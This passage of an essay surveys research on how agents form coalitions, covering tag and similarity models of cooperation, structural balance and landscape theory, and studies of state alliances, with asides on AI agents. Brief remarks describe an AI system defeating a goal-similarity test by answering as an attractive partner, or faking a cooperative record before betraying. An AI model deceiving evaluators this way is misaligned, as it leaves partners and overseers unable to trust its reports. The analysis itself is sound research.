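Helping one's own kind also tends to separate the groups physically. Traulsen and Claussen (2004), in *Similarity based cooperation and spatial segregation*, put red and blue agents on a grid and measured separation on a scale from 0, where every small area has the same mix of colours, to 1, where no area has both. A random arrangement scores 0.273, and their agents reached 0.715. They then let agents look one step ahead. An agent began to help everyone if it expected its neighbours to help it in the next round, and went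 back to helping only its own colour if at least two neighbours were likely to exploit it. When helpers gave up less than 40% of what recipients gained, agents freely helped neighbours of the other colour, although red and blue agents still lived apart. Agents could safely help the other colour because they could withdraw that help. This worked only when all the agents updated at the same moment.

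In a newer model, favouritism can lose even without foresight. *Heterogeneous fragmentation of empty sites promotes cooperation in phenotypically diverse populations* (Zhang, Hadzibeganovic and Han, 2025) uses the *snowdrift game*, in which snow blocks the road for two drivers. Both gain b if either clears the road. Clearing it takes c from the payoff of a driver who digs alone, and the two share that loss if both dig. Digging alone is better than staying stuck, whereas in the donation game helping never benefits the helper. The agents had the same four strategies as Hammond and Axelrod's and copied their most successful neighbour. Thirty per cent of the grid's cells were permanently empty.

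Agents that helped only those with their own tag did best under most conditions. When the cost of helping was two-thirds of the benefit, they dominated regardless of the number of tags or the layout of the empty cells. But when the cost was only 18% of the benefit, with eight tags and scattered empty cells, agents that helped everyone made up nearly 90% of the population. Favouring one's own tag became common again when the empty cells were clumped together.

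One likely reason is that two neighbours with different tags both stay stuck if each helps only its own kind. With eight tags there are many such pairs, and each misses a large gain when digging takes little effort. This is the closest a tag model comes to broad pluralism, and it requires many tags, the right map and help that takes little effort. Agents that communicate over the internet have no obvious counterpart to the map.

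### Faked tags and tags that mark outsiders

If a tag attracts help, agents that never help have a reason to copy it. Suppose a fraction h of the population are helpers with a certain tag, a fraction f have copied the tag but never help, and everyone else has another tag. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by c = 1 and raises the recipient's by b = 3. Helpers help everyone with the tag, so a helper's average payoff per encounter is 3h − (h + f), while a faker's is 3h. The tag therefore stays reliable only if displaying it lowers a faker's payoff by more than the difference, h + f, and lowers an honest helper's payoff little or not at all.

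Riolo and colleagues made a similar point in their reply, distinguishing tags that are easy to copy from tags that are hard to copy, such as a language or an accent. A model name typed into a message is about as easy to copy as a tag can be, but a habit learned over months of training is harder to imitate, at least for a different model.

An honest tag can also stop being useful if it brings its bearers so much help that everyone eventually has it, because it then no longer distinguishes helpers from refusers. McAvity and colleagues describe this puzzle, known as Crozier's paradox. For tags to remain useful, something has to keep producing new ones.

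Agents can also use tags to decide whom to refuse. In McAvity and colleagues' own model, each agent has a separate rule for each tag, such as "help tags 1, 2 and 4 but not 3", and never compares another agent's tag with its own. When helping took little from the helper, the agents that survived still helped only agents with their own tag. An agent therefore doesn't need to know its own tag to favour others that share it. Such rules could also lead everyone else to exclude one group. Members of that group would gain by hiding their tag, so it would identify them reliably only if it were hard to remove.

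The agents in all these models are far simpler than current AI systems. Experimenters have since shown labels directly to language models, which gives better evidence of how such systems respond to labels.

### Seeing how another agent decides

A tag can be faked because an agent can change its behaviour without changing its tag. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies a signal that doesn't have this weakness. Before two agents act, each sees a single number that indicates how different their decision rules are. If one of them adopts a less cooperative rule, the number changes.

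Their main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent either helps, which gives the other 3, or refuses, which gives itself 1. Both get 3 if both help and 1 if both refuse. If only one helps, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. This is the donation game from before, with 1 added to every payoff.

Each agent has a threshold and helps if the difference it sees is no greater than that threshold. That difference is the gap between the two agents' thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. If both thresholds are 1, the gap is zero and the error never exceeds 1, so both agents always help.

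Suppose the first agent lowers its threshold by d, where d is at most 1/2, in order to refuse more often. It now sees d plus the error and helps only if the total is at most 1 − d, which has a probability of 1 − 2d. The second agent also sees d plus the error, but its threshold is still 1, so it helps with a probability of 1 − d. The first agent's payoff is

3(1 − d) + 2d = 3 − d

It gains 2d by helping less often and loses 3d because the other agent does the same. The table gives examples, including one with a larger d.

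| First agent's threshold | Chance that it helps | Chance that the second agent helps | First agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 |

Raising the threshold above 1 brings no gain either, because it creates a gap without making the first agent any more cooperative. Neither agent can gain by changing its rule alone, so the pair of rules is an *equilibrium*. The same argument works whenever an agent gains at least twice as much from being helped as it loses by helping. But two agents that always refuse are also in equilibrium, so a similarity signal makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

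This calculation doesn't require the agents to have similar goals. The first might work for a conservation charity and the second for a travel company, and each could use computing time worth 1 to its own work to do a task worth 3 to the other. Over the four possible outcomes, the correlation between their payoffs is −0.6, which is a goal distance of 1.6 on a scale that ends at 2. They still cooperate because they decide in the same way and each can see that the other does. A coalition built on this signal could include agents with very distant goals and exclude an agent with close goals but an unfamiliar decision rule.

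Close goals can lead one agent to help another without a similarity signal. If the charity's agent valued each unit of the travel agent's gain at more than a third of a unit of its own, it would help even an agent that always refused to help. But it would have to know the other agent's goals, whereas the similarity signal requires only a comparison of decision rules.

Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that any outcome that gives each agent more than it could guarantee for itself can be an equilibrium, for some way of measuring the difference between rules. This result is much broader, but its value is limited because the measure has to suit the outcome. Under a few natural conditions on the measure, the best equilibrium in games like this one treats both agents equally.

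Agents may not find these equilibria by themselves. The researchers trained pairs of small neural networks on a more complicated version of the game, in which full cooperation was worth −1 to each and full refusal −5. When each network only learned its best response to the other, all 26 runs ended in refusal or very close to it. In another 28 runs, each network first learned to cooperate with copies of itself and to refuse random opponents, and then trained against the other network. The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage but quickly lost some of that cooperation in the second. Of these 28 runs, 26 reached partial cooperation, and the average score over all 28 was about −2.8.

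Sharing a decision rule isn't enough for agents to cooperate, as the fight among the three Claude agents showed. The agents must also be able to see that their rules are alike, and each must expect a change in its own rule to affect what the other does.

### What would make an AI system's goals readable

An agent can signal similarity most easily by stating it, but a statement is also the easiest signal to fake. The agents that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied accepted one another's factual claims without checking them.

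A developer could attach a cryptographic signature to its model's messages to prove which model wrote them. But agents running the same model can have opposite instructions, so the signature would have to cover the instructions as well. Many users would object, since a buyer's agent that reveals its instructions may also reveal the highest price it will pay.

Two systems could go further and show each other everything. In the oldest proposal of this kind, a program cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Oesterheld and colleagues consider full transparency unrealistic in most settings. It is also difficult for neural networks, because at least one of them would have to take in a network at least as large as itself. Even with full access, a system would have to infer what the other was likely to do, because a network's billions of parameters contain no list of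 its goals.

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a mediator could supply the similarity signal instead, or that agents might see that the same code base produced them. In their experiments, the signal came from comparing what the two networks would do across a sample of situations. A mediator could measure goal distance similarly, by having two systems choose between many pairs of outcomes and correlating their preferences. Each system would learn how close the other's goals were to its own without seeing the other's instructions.

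A system that recognised this test could defeat it by answering as an attractive partner would. The sample might also leave out the outcomes that matter, as it would if the test asked Charles and Francis only about fires.

A record of past behaviour is harder to fake because a system has to give something up to build it, but the record is less reliable when betrayal would bring a large gain. If each act of help loses a system 1 point and a later betrayal would gain it 50, a system with hostile goals could help twenty times as a disguise and still gain 30 overall. Records and test results also go out of date, since an operator can replace a system's instructions in seconds. A partner would therefore need to know that the configuration the mediator tested is the one now making the decision.

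## How pairwise friendship and hostility divide a population into blocs

An agent that can't read another's goals may still know who the other's friends and enemies are. If a stranger is working against the agent's closest partner, that alone is a reason to treat the stranger as an opponent. The psychologist Fritz Heider proposed in 1946 that people adjust their relationships in this way. His idea grew into *structural balance* theory, which predicts how friendships and hostilities between pairs will divide a population.

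### Three agents at a time

Structural balance theory gives each pair of agents a sign, plus if they are friendly and minus if they are hostile. A *triad* is any three agents and the links between them. It is *balanced* if the product of its three signs is positive, which means it has either no hostile links or two. *Structural balance in complex networks* (Vaccario, Górski and colleagues, 2026) connects the balanced triads with two sayings, that a friend's friend is a friend and that an enemy's enemy is a friend. In an unbalanced triad, either two enemies share a friend, or all three agents are enemies and any two could gain by uniting against the third.

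Charles, Francis and the duke of Milan formed a balanced triad. The correlation between Charles's goals and the duke's was 0.65, and the other two correlations were negative, so Charles and the duke were friends with a common enemy, Francis. If three kings each wanted Milan for himself and didn't care which rival got it if he couldn't, every correlation would be −0.5. Two of them might well unite against the third, but their goals wouldn't determine which two.

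Suppose A is friendly with B and C, which are hostile to each other. Any one of three changes would remove the tension: B and C make peace, A drops B, or A drops C. Nothing within the triad favours one change over the others. Now suppose there is also D, which is friendly with A and B but hostile to C.

| Change | Unbalanced triads afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | A–B–C and A–C–D |
| B and C make peace | A–C–D and B–C–D |
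| A drops B | A–B–D and A–C–D |
| A drops C | None |

The only single change that now reduces the number of unbalanced triads is for A to end its friendship with C. That leaves C alone against the other three, although A had no quarrel with it and neither A's goals nor C's have changed.

Dorwin Cartwright and Frank Harary proved in 1956 that if every pair is either friendly or hostile and every triad is balanced, meaning it has zero or two hostile links, the population is either united or split into two hostile groups. The proof puts any one agent and its friends in one group and its enemies in another. Two of its friends must be friendly with each other, or their triad with the agent would have one hostile link. Two of its enemies must also be friendly with each other, or their triad with the agent would have three hostile links. A friend and an enemy must be hostile to each other, or their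 triad with the agent would have only one hostile link.

This rules out a third bloc and neutral agents. The sociologist James Davis later proposed a weaker version of the theory that allows three agents to be mutual enemies, so a population can split into any number of hostile groups.

### Balance without thinking about third parties

Tuan Minh Pham, Jan Korbel, Rudi Hanel and Stefan Thurner argued in 2022 that agents don't need to keep track of their friends' friends and enemies, although balance theory seems to require it. In their simulation, individuals looked at only one other individual at a time and preferred those similar to themselves, a tendency called *homophily*. The simulated society still had the mix of triads that the theory predicts. According to the Complexity Science Hub's *Birds of a feather flock together. And that makes societies stable*, the researchers confirmed the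 result with data from Pardus, an online game in which some 100,000 players trade, make friends and fight.

If there is only one yes-or-no issue, and agents befriend everyone who agrees with them and oppose everyone who doesn't, the "yes" agents form one friendly group and the "no" agents another, so every triad is balanced. Something similar happens with goals in general. If A's goals have a correlation above 0.71 with both B's and C's, then B's and C's goals can't be negatively correlated. So two of an agent's friends can be enemies only if at least one of the friendships is fairly weak.

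AI agents could therefore end up in two hostile blocs without any of them reasoning about alliances. But the argument only works if similarity leads to friendship, which isn't always true. *The Structure of Negative Social Ties in Rural Village Networks* reports that villagers also tended to dislike people similar to themselves. For example, two people of the same sex had at least three times the odds of being antagonists. This is probably because similar people meet more often, which gives them more chances to quarrel as well as to become friends.

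Evidence for balance is also stronger for triads than for whole populations. *Multidimensional attributes expose Heider balance dynamics to measurements* followed students over six terms and found that most triads were balanced on every topic, but they lasted only a few terms. Vaccario and colleagues find that system-wide balance is the least well supported part of the theory. Most pairs of states are neither allied nor in open conflict, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. The pattern of alliances and conflicts between states is closer to balance than it would be if alliances and conflicts were shuffled at random among the same pairs, but it has not moved steadily toward balance over time.

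### Landscape theory

Balance theory treats all friendships as equally strong and all agents as equally important. Robert Axelrod and D. Scott Bennett removed both assumptions in *A Landscape Theory of Aggregation* (1993). Each agent i has a size sᵢ, and each pair has a *propensity* pᵢⱼ, which is positive if the two are inclined to be on the same side and negative if they are hostile. Every agent belongs to one of two coalitions. The distance dᵢⱼ is 0 if i and j are in the same coalition and 1 if they are in different ones. An agent's *frustration* is

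Fᵢ = Σⱼ sⱼ pᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ

so separation from a large friend raises it a lot, and separation from a large enemy lowers it a lot. Weighting each agent's frustration by its size and adding up gives the *energy* of the whole arrangement:

E = Σᵢ sᵢ Fᵢ = Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢ sⱼ pᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ

Agents switch sides one at a time, and only if this lowers their own frustration. When agent i switches, only the terms in E for pairs that include i change. The sum counts each of these pairs twice, so E changes by 2sᵢ times the change in Fᵢ. Every switch therefore lowers the energy. There are finitely many ways to divide the agents, so the switching must eventually stop at a *local minimum*, an arrangement that no single switch can improve. The theory's name comes from picturing the arrangements as a landscape in which the population rolls downhill into a valley. The argument requires each pair's propensity to be mutual. Otherwise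 the switching might never stop, as with the red agent that wanted to be alone and the blue one that wanted company.

Suppose A has size 3, B has size 2, and C and D each have size 1. A and B are hostile, with a propensity of −2. C and D are close friends, with a propensity of 3, and each has a propensity of 1 toward both A and B. There are eight possible arrangements:

| Coalitions | Energy | What happens next |
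|---|---|---|
| {A, C, D} and {B} | −16 | Nobody moves |
| {A} and {B, C, D} | −12 | Nobody moves |
| {A, C} and {B, D} | −8 | C or D joins the other |
| {A, D} and {B, C} | −8 | C or D joins the other |
| All four together | 0 | A or B leaves |
| {A, B, C} and {D} | 16 | Any of several moves lowers the energy |
| {A, B, D} and {C} | 16 | Any of several moves lowers the energy |
| {A, B} and {C, D} | 20 | Any of several moves lowers the energy |

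Two arrangements are stable: {A, C, D} with B alone, and {B, C, D} with A alone. Which one forms depends on where the four start and who moves first. If all four start together, C and D stay with A if B leaves first, and with B if A leaves first. If they start as {A, C} and {B, D}, the outcome depends on whether C joins D or D joins C first.

The second stable arrangement is worse for C and D, which each have a frustration of 3 in B's coalition and would have 2 in A's. But if C switched alone, it would lose both B and D, and its frustration would rise to 5. C and D could lower their frustration only by moving together, which the model doesn't allow. AI agents that can make binding agreements might easily move together.

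### Seventeen nations and nine computer firms

Axelrod and Bennett tested the theory on the alignment of European countries in the Second World War. They included the five major powers and the twelve countries that had a defence or neutrality pact with at least one of them. A country's size came from an index of its population, industry and armed forces. To get the propensity between two countries, they added five scores with equal weight:

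- −1 for an ethnic conflict;
- −1 for a border dispute;
- −1 for a recent war;
- +1 if both were democratic, fascist or communist, and −1 if their governments were of different types;
- between −1 and +1 for religion, depending on how many people in each country shared a faith.

Seventeen countries can form two coalitions in 65,536 ways. With data from 1936, the lowest-energy arrangement matched the Allies and the Axis except that it put Poland and Portugal with Germany. With data from 1939, only Portugal was misplaced. A random division would get at least 15 of the 17 countries right about once in 426 attempts.

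Axelrod and Bennett reported a second local minimum for 1936, in which the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Greece stood against everyone else. *Axelrod and Bennett's model of competing bimodal coalitions*, a short mathematical analysis of the theory, points out that the countries' starting arrangement affects which minimum they reach. The theory therefore didn't rule out a European war against the Soviet Union, although it gave that alignment a higher energy.

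This is an impressive result for such crude scores, but it is a single case, and the researchers knew how the war had turned out when they chose what to measure. The result also depends only partly on similarity, because three of the five scores measure old grievances and can only be negative. In *On Alliance Prediction by Energy Minimization, Neutrality and Separation of Players*, the physicist Hatamian reproduced the calculation and added up each country's propensities toward the two sides, weighted by size. In 1939, Italy's total was +1.29 with the Axis and −8.14 with the Allies. So in the model, Italy sided with Germany much more because of its hostility toward the Allies than because of its closeness to Germany.

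In *Coalition Formation in Standard-Setting Alliances* (1995), Axelrod, Bennett and three co-authors applied a modified version of the model to nine computer companies. In 1988, each company had to choose between two alliances that backed competing standards for the Unix operating system. The researchers assumed that a company wanted to join a large alliance but avoid its rivals, especially the closest ones. One of the stable arrangements they found came close to the actual alliances. Similarity pushes these companies apart because those that make the same kind of computer compete for the same customers. The mathematics is almost the same as for the nations, but the propensity between similar agents has the opposite sign.

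### The physicists' objections, and room for neutrals

Axelrod and Bennett borrowed their mathematics from the physics of magnets, and some physicists objected. In a *spin glass*, a type of disordered magnet, some pairs of atoms tend to point in the same direction and others in opposite directions. When these tendencies conflict, no arrangement can fit them all. Physicists call this conflict *frustration*, and it is the equivalent of an unbalanced triad. It can produce many arrangements with nearly equal energy, which makes the system unstable.

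Galam (1998), in *Comment on "A landscape theory of aggregation"*, argued that the model fitted to the 17 countries contains no frustration of this kind. In Galam's account, the model is equivalent to an ordinary magnet with its directions relabelled, so conclusions about instability don't follow from it. If Galam is right, the countries' relations were already balanced, and they would fall into two blocs without any difficult choices.

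Hatamian regards this as mainly a dispute about words, since Axelrod and Bennett used "frustration" to mean an agent's discomfort. But some evidence also goes against Galam's claim. If relations were perfectly balanced, no country could be friendly overall with both opposing sides. In Hatamian's figures for 1939, Portugal's totals were positive with both the Allies (0.144) and the Axis (0.195). The data therefore seem to contain at least a little frustration, and it affects Portugal, the one country that the model misplaced.

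Galam also objected that the model allows only two coalitions. This objection matters more for predicting blocs, because a model that sorts everyone into two camps can show who would side with whom, but it can't show that two camps would form.

Hatamian therefore added a neutral camp at a distance d from both sides, which are still 1 apart. Siding with the Axis separates Portugal from the Allies and adds 0.144 to the energy. Neutrality partly separates it from both and adds d × (0.144 + 0.195), so it gives the lower energy if d is below 0.144/0.339, or about 0.42. In the full calculation, Portugal was neutral, as it was in reality, for values of d up to 0.44, and every other country stayed on the same side as before.

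The distance d represents how much a neutral agent gives up in its relations with both sides. If neutrals can keep trading with everyone, d is small and even an agent that leans toward one side may stay neutral. Hatamian added Sweden, which leaned heavily toward the Axis in the model, and it became neutral only when d was below 0.16. However, the model placed Switzerland firmly with the Allies, so it misses at least one important cause of neutrality.

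Portugal also moved to the Allies when Hatamian assumed that both friendship and hostility weaken with physical distance. The other countries again stayed in the same blocs over a wide range of assumptions. This makes it less likely that the original success depended on some detail of the set-up.

### Blocs that faded when the Cold War ended

In *Did the Cold War Produce Development Clusters in Africa?*, Castañeda Dower, Gokmen and colleagues (2021) applied landscape theory to many more countries. They scored the similarity of each pair of African states using shared borders, a common colonial ruler, and physical, genetic, linguistic and religious distance. They deliberately left out ideology and the two superpowers. The continent can be divided in two in more than 140 trillion ways, but they could find the best division exactly by converting the problem into one that fast algorithms can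 solve.

More than 80 arrangements were stable when countries could only switch alone. Nine of these remained stable when any two countries could switch together, and four when any three could. Only one was stable when groups of any size could switch, and it divided the continent roughly into north and south. Moving in groups can therefore remove most of the influence of history, at least when agents can coordinate easily.

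The researchers then compared this division with voting in the UN General Assembly. For votes between 1960 and 1991, the division helped predict which African countries voted with the United States and which with the Soviet Union, and it did better than over 90% of random divisions. It no longer predicted votes after the Cold War.

Africa's borders, languages and religions were much the same in 1995 as in 1985, so similarity alone can't explain why the voting blocs faded. A plausible explanation is that the superpowers' rivalry gave countries a reason to take sides, and similarity influenced which side they took. A population of AI systems could likewise contain a clear dividing line that has little effect until a larger conflict makes it hard to stay neutral.

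### Weak hostility and disagreements that cut across each other

In the four-agent example, A and B separate because their hostility outweighs their friendships with C and D. Leaving the grand coalition raises A's frustration by 2 because it loses two friends, and lowers it by 2 × 2 = 4 because it gets away from B. If the propensity between A and B were −0.5 instead of −2, getting away from B would lower A's frustration by only 1, so A would stay. B would also stay, because getting away from A would lower its frustration by 1.5, while losing C and D would still raise it by 2. The grand coalition would then be the only stable arrangement, even though it includes two enemies. Shared friends can therefore keep rivals in the same coalition if the rivals' hostility is weak enough.

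Hostility tends to be weaker when disagreements cut across one another. Suppose agents take positions on 100 yes-or-no issues, and an agent's position on one doesn't predict its position on the others. Two agents will then typically agree on 45 to 55 of them, which gives them little reason for either friendship or hostility. If every agent instead answers yes to all 100 or no to all 100, each pair agrees on everything or on nothing.

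Cross-cutting disagreements also produce unbalanced triads. Suppose two agents are friends if they agree on most of three issues and enemies otherwise. X says yes to all three, Y says no only to the first, and Z says no only to the second. X agrees with each of them on two issues, but Y and Z agree only on the third, so X's two friends are enemies. If agents pick their positions on a large number of issues at random, half of all triads will be unbalanced.

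*Homophily based on few attributes can impede structural balance* (Górski, Bochenina and colleagues, 2020) studies whether agents can escape from this state by changing their minds. At each step, the computer picks three agents at random. If their triad is unbalanced, one agent changes its position on one issue to help repair it. But the change also affects that agent's relations with every other agent, so it may unbalance other triads.

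In a large population, agents could reach general friendship only if the number of issues was at least about 0.64 times the square of the number of agents. For 100 agents, that is roughly 6,400 issues. Just below that threshold, the share of friendly links still depended on how eager the agents were to make peace. With far fewer issues, their eagerness made no difference, and half of the links remained hostile and half of the triads unbalanced. Such a population has plenty of conflict, but it doesn't settle into two blocs, because agents keep finding that their enemies are also their friends' friends. (The result is for very large populations. Small groups can stumble into balance by chance.)

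The outcome depends on how many relationships each agent considers. In *Balanced and fragmented phases in societies with homophily and social balance* (2020), agents that consider a substantial share of their triads at once, instead of repairing a single one, can reach a balanced but divided society with any number of issues. AI agents that track many relationships might therefore split into blocs in conditions where agents that track fewer would stay mixed.

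*A Network Approach to Geopolitics* (Liu, Redding and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same amount of disagreement can divide a population deeply or hardly at all. In the paper's simplest model, each country's action is a weighted average of what it wants and what its partners do. Suppose four countries form two close pairs. Each gives a weight of 0.5 to what it wants, 0.4 to its close partner's action, and 0.05 to the action of each country in the other pair. On every issue, two countries want +1 and two want −1.

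| Who disagrees | What the countries want | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| One pair against the other | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +0.71, +0.71, −0.71, −0.71 |
| The members of each pair | +1, −1, +1, −1 | +0.36, −0.36, +0.36, −0.36 |

When the disagreement is between the pairs, each country's partner supports its position. When it is within each pair, the partners pull each other toward the middle, and their actions end up half as far apart as in the first case. In the full model, countries can also use resources to influence one another, which brings their actions closer together. When influence takes a moderate amount of resources, polarisation falls from 0.71 to 0.48 if the disagreement is between pairs, and from 0.36 to 0.19 if it is within them. The fewer resources influence takes, the less polarised the actions become.

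Liu and colleagues estimated the actual network for each decade by comparing UN votes with 37 measures of countries' interests and political institutions. In the 1960s, the main division was between the Western and Soviet blocs. In the 1970s, it separated the major powers, including the United States and the Soviet Union, from the developing world. The East–West division returned in the 1980s. Since the 1990s, the United States and Western Europe have been at one end and China at the other, with much of the Global South in between.

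Political institutions are a rough stand-in for goals, and the researchers inferred the network partly from the same votes it is supposed to explain. But the links they found match outside evidence, such as trade, geographical distance and shared languages.

They then used the estimates to predict what would happen if China's domestic interests moved toward those of the United States. China's actions would change less than its interests, because its partners would hold it back. Syria, North Korea and Iran would also change their actions, even though their own interests stayed the same. Agents whose goals have become similar may therefore remain on different sides while they keep their old partners.

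## Do similar states ally? Evidence from two centuries

States have left a longer public record of their coalitions than almost any other kind of agent. If similar goals lead to coalitions, we should see it in that record. Political scientists can't observe a state's goals directly, so many have used similar *regimes*, or political systems, as a proxy for similar goals and tested whether states with similar regimes ally more often.

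### One row for every pair and year

The usual data set has a row for every pair of states in every year. A hundred states make 4,950 pairs, so a decade gives 49,500 rows. Each row records whether the two states were allies, how similar their regimes were, and other factors that might explain an alliance, such as the distance between them, a common enemy or a shared culture. A regression estimates how much regime similarity changes the chance of an alliance when the other factors stay the same.

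In *Permanent Friends?*, Gartzke and Weisiger (2012) measure similarity using a data set that rates each state from 0 to 10 on democratic institutions and again on autocratic ones. They subtract the second rating from the first, add 10 and halve the result. A state rated 10 and 0 scores 10, a state rated 1 and 7 scores 2, and the difference between them is 8. This measures how much the states' institutions differ, which may or may not track how much their goals differ.

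A raw count of alliances between democracies would be misleading because it depends on how many democracies there are. If the number of democracies among 100 states rises from 20 to 60, the share of all pairs in which both states are democracies rises from 3.8% to 36%. Alliances between democracies would then become more common even if states chose their partners at random.

Another problem, which is harder to fix, is that one treaty can produce many rows of data. Twelve states founded NATO in 1949, which makes 66 pairs, so one negotiation adds 66 rows a year. A standard correction allows for the same pair reappearing each year, but not for 66 pairs having signed the same treaty.

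### The Cold War exception

Simon and Gartzke (1996), in *Political System Similarity And The Choice of Allies*, re-examined the belief that democracies tend to ally with one another, accounting for how many democracies were available as partners. They found little connection between regime type and choice of ally, except in the Cold War blocs.

*Democracy, Political Similarity, and International Alliances, 1816-1992* (Lai and Reiter, 2000) examines all pairs of states over that period. After 1945, states with similar regimes were more likely to ally, but two democracies were no more likely to do so than two autocracies. Distance, threat, common culture and the lessons states had drawn from earlier experience also affected which states allied, but trade did not.

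The link is strongest in the period when two superpowers with opposed regimes were each collecting allies. Of NATO's 66 founding pairs, 55 were democratic (the other 11 all include Portugal, then a dictatorship). The Warsaw Pact's eight founders add 28 communist pairs. These two treaties supply 83 pairs of similar allies, but they don't represent 83 separate decisions to seek a similar partner, and most Warsaw Pact members had little choice about joining.

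Jaeger (2025) takes the opposite view in *Why democracies stick together*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Jaeger argues that democracies rarely join alliances led by non-democracies, and that prosperous democracies tend to ally with one another. But since 1945 the most powerful alliance leader has been a democracy, so a state that only wanted the strongest protector would usually have joined an alliance led by a democracy, whatever it thought of democracy.

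Once states have formed an alliance, whether they keep it may depend more on how peaceful their region is than on their regimes. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, estimate that states honoured about two-thirds of the alliances tested by war over the past two centuries. Gibler and Nieman (2019), in *Peaceful Neighborhoods and Democratic Differences*, studied how alliances ended between 1920 and 2001 and concluded that their reliability depended on the region, and that regime type had no additional effect. Alliances lasted in peaceful regions, where states were unlikely to need them. Those meant to deter an attacker were particularly unreliable.

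### When a shared identity becomes common

Gartzke and Weisiger suggest why the link between similarity and alliance might hold in some periods but not others. A shared trait helps agents tell friends from enemies only while some agents lack it. When democracies were few and threatened by autocracies, they had good reason to overlook their other differences. As democracy spread, the threat shrank and those differences began to matter.

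They built a simulation of this argument. Each actor has a regime r, which is either democratic (1) or autocratic (0), and a position s on a second scale, such as economic policy. Actor i's utility is

uᵢ = −Σⱼ (rᵢ − rⱼ)² − α Σⱼ (sᵢ − sⱼ)²

so every actor unlike i lowers it. The weight α rises with the share of actors that have i's regime. In each round, the computer picks one actor at random and lets it conquer another, whose positions it replaces with its own. All positions then shift slightly at random.

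Suppose a democracy can conquer either another democracy that is 0.8 away on the economic scale or an autocracy that is 0.1 away. While democracies are rare and α is 1, conquest removes a loss of 0.64 in the first case and 1.01 in the second, so the democracy attacks the autocracy. Once democracies are common and α is 2, the figures are 1.28 and 1.02, so it attacks the other democracy, even though the distances between the three states haven't changed.

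| Share of democracies in the simulation | Two democracies fight | Two autocracies fight | A mixed pair fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% to 46%, roughly the historical range | 0.57% | 0.83% | 3.7% |
| 0% to 100% | 0.77% | 0.78% | 3.8% |

The two regimes in the simulation differ only in name. Democracies look more peaceful with one another in the first row only because they are rarer, and the gap nearly disappears in the second. In both rows, a mixed pair is far more likely to fight than a pair with the same regime.

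A companion paper, Gartzke and Weisiger's *Fading Friendships* (2012), applies the argument to alliances. In its agent-based model, actors propose alliances to one another, and an actor that already has an ally needs that ally's approval to add a third member. Gartzke and Weisiger also use evidence from real alliances to argue that democracies are eager to ally with one another when they are scarce, and become less so as democracy spreads. An appendix, *Results from Alternate Specifications of the Agent-Based Model*, reports largely the same results with different numbers of actors, more or fewer issues, and other assumptions about how allies combine their strength.

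The conflict simulation assumes that actors give a shared identity less weight as it becomes common, and this is the assumption that most needs evidence. The historical support for it is also somewhat fragile. When Gartzke and Weisiger added trade to their analysis of military disputes, the effect of a pair's regimes no longer showed statistically significant variation with the share of democracies in the world. Adding trade limited the data to 1950–2000 and removed almost 40% of the rows, so there may simply have been too little data left to detect the variation.

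If they are right, a bloc held together by a common label will loosen as it succeeds. As with the tags in evolutionary models, a label that every agent has can't help any of them choose partners, so they would choose by smaller differences instead.

### Joining the same organisations

States join international organisations far more often than they sign defence pacts, which gives researchers more decisions to study. *Autocratic and Democratic Clubs* (Tallberg and Vikberg, 2025) examines formal and informal organisations between 1925 and 2010. Before 1946, their membership ranged fairly evenly from all-autocratic to all-democratic. During the Cold War, organisations clustered at the two extremes, and after 1990 the balance shifted toward the democratic end. By 2010, 53 of 214 informal organisations had only democratic members and nine had only autocratic ones.

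The share of states that are democracies explains some of this. Five states picked at random will all be democratic 0.2% of the time if 30% of states are democracies, and 8% of the time if 60% are. To account for this, Tallberg and Vikberg followed each state's relation to each regional organisation it could realistically join, and tested whether the state's chance of joining changed when its regime changed. They controlled for alliances, exports and region.

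| Period | New democracy, all-democratic organisation | New autocracy, all-autocratic organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Cold War | +1.9 percentage points | +0.9 |
| After the Cold War | +0.8 | +0.3 |

These are changes in the chance of joining in a given year. That chance is only around half a percent to begin with, so even small changes are relatively large. Over the whole period, becoming a democracy raised the chance of joining an all-democratic organisation by 0.8 percentage points. The share of the organisation's members with which the state had a defence alliance would have to rise by 73 percentage points to have the same effect.

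The decline after the Cold War fits Gartzke and Weisiger's argument, since democracies had become common. It fits equally well with Tallberg and Vikberg's own explanation that sorting is strongest when two great powers with rival regimes compete for followers. Both conditions changed at about the same time, so the data can't easily separate the two explanations.

A record of who joined an organisation also can't show whether the new member or the existing members made the choice. Romania entered the Council of Europe in 1993, soon after it became more democratic. The Council expects its members to accept the rule of law and human rights, so Romania's entry may reflect the existing members' control over admission as much as Romania's own preference. Tallberg and Vikberg also found no sign that states leave organisations whose members have different regimes.

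These patterns may not be permanent. *Democracy, Autocracy, and International Organization Membership* (Fairley, Pevehouse and colleagues, 2025) examines the related question of whether democracies belong to more international organisations of any kind. They did over the whole period from 1816 to 2023, but when the data were analysed in shorter, moving windows, the link generally held only in the 1940s and 1950s and again from the 1970s to the 1990s. Most earlier studies had used data from the second half of the twentieth century.

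Similar regimes do benefit from joining together. According to IGCC's *Five Questions on How Dictators Clubs Are Defending Autocracy*, an interview from a University of California research institute, membership of a highly autocratic club such as the Gulf Cooperation Council makes a regime more than six times as likely to survive. But a review in *Studies in Intelligence* (2025) of Maria Debre's book *The Dictators' Club* reports that autocratic regimes were just as likely to lose power to another autocracy however autocratic their fellow members were, so the clubs seem to protect autocracy more than individual autocrats.

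### Threats, and who counts as one

Stephen Walt's *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) presents similarity as a minor cause of alliances. Walt studied 36 alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 and concluded that states mainly ally against whichever state threatens them most. The threat depends on that state's overall power, how near it is, how well it can attack and how aggressive it seems. Ideology matters mostly when states are secure enough to let it guide their choice of allies.

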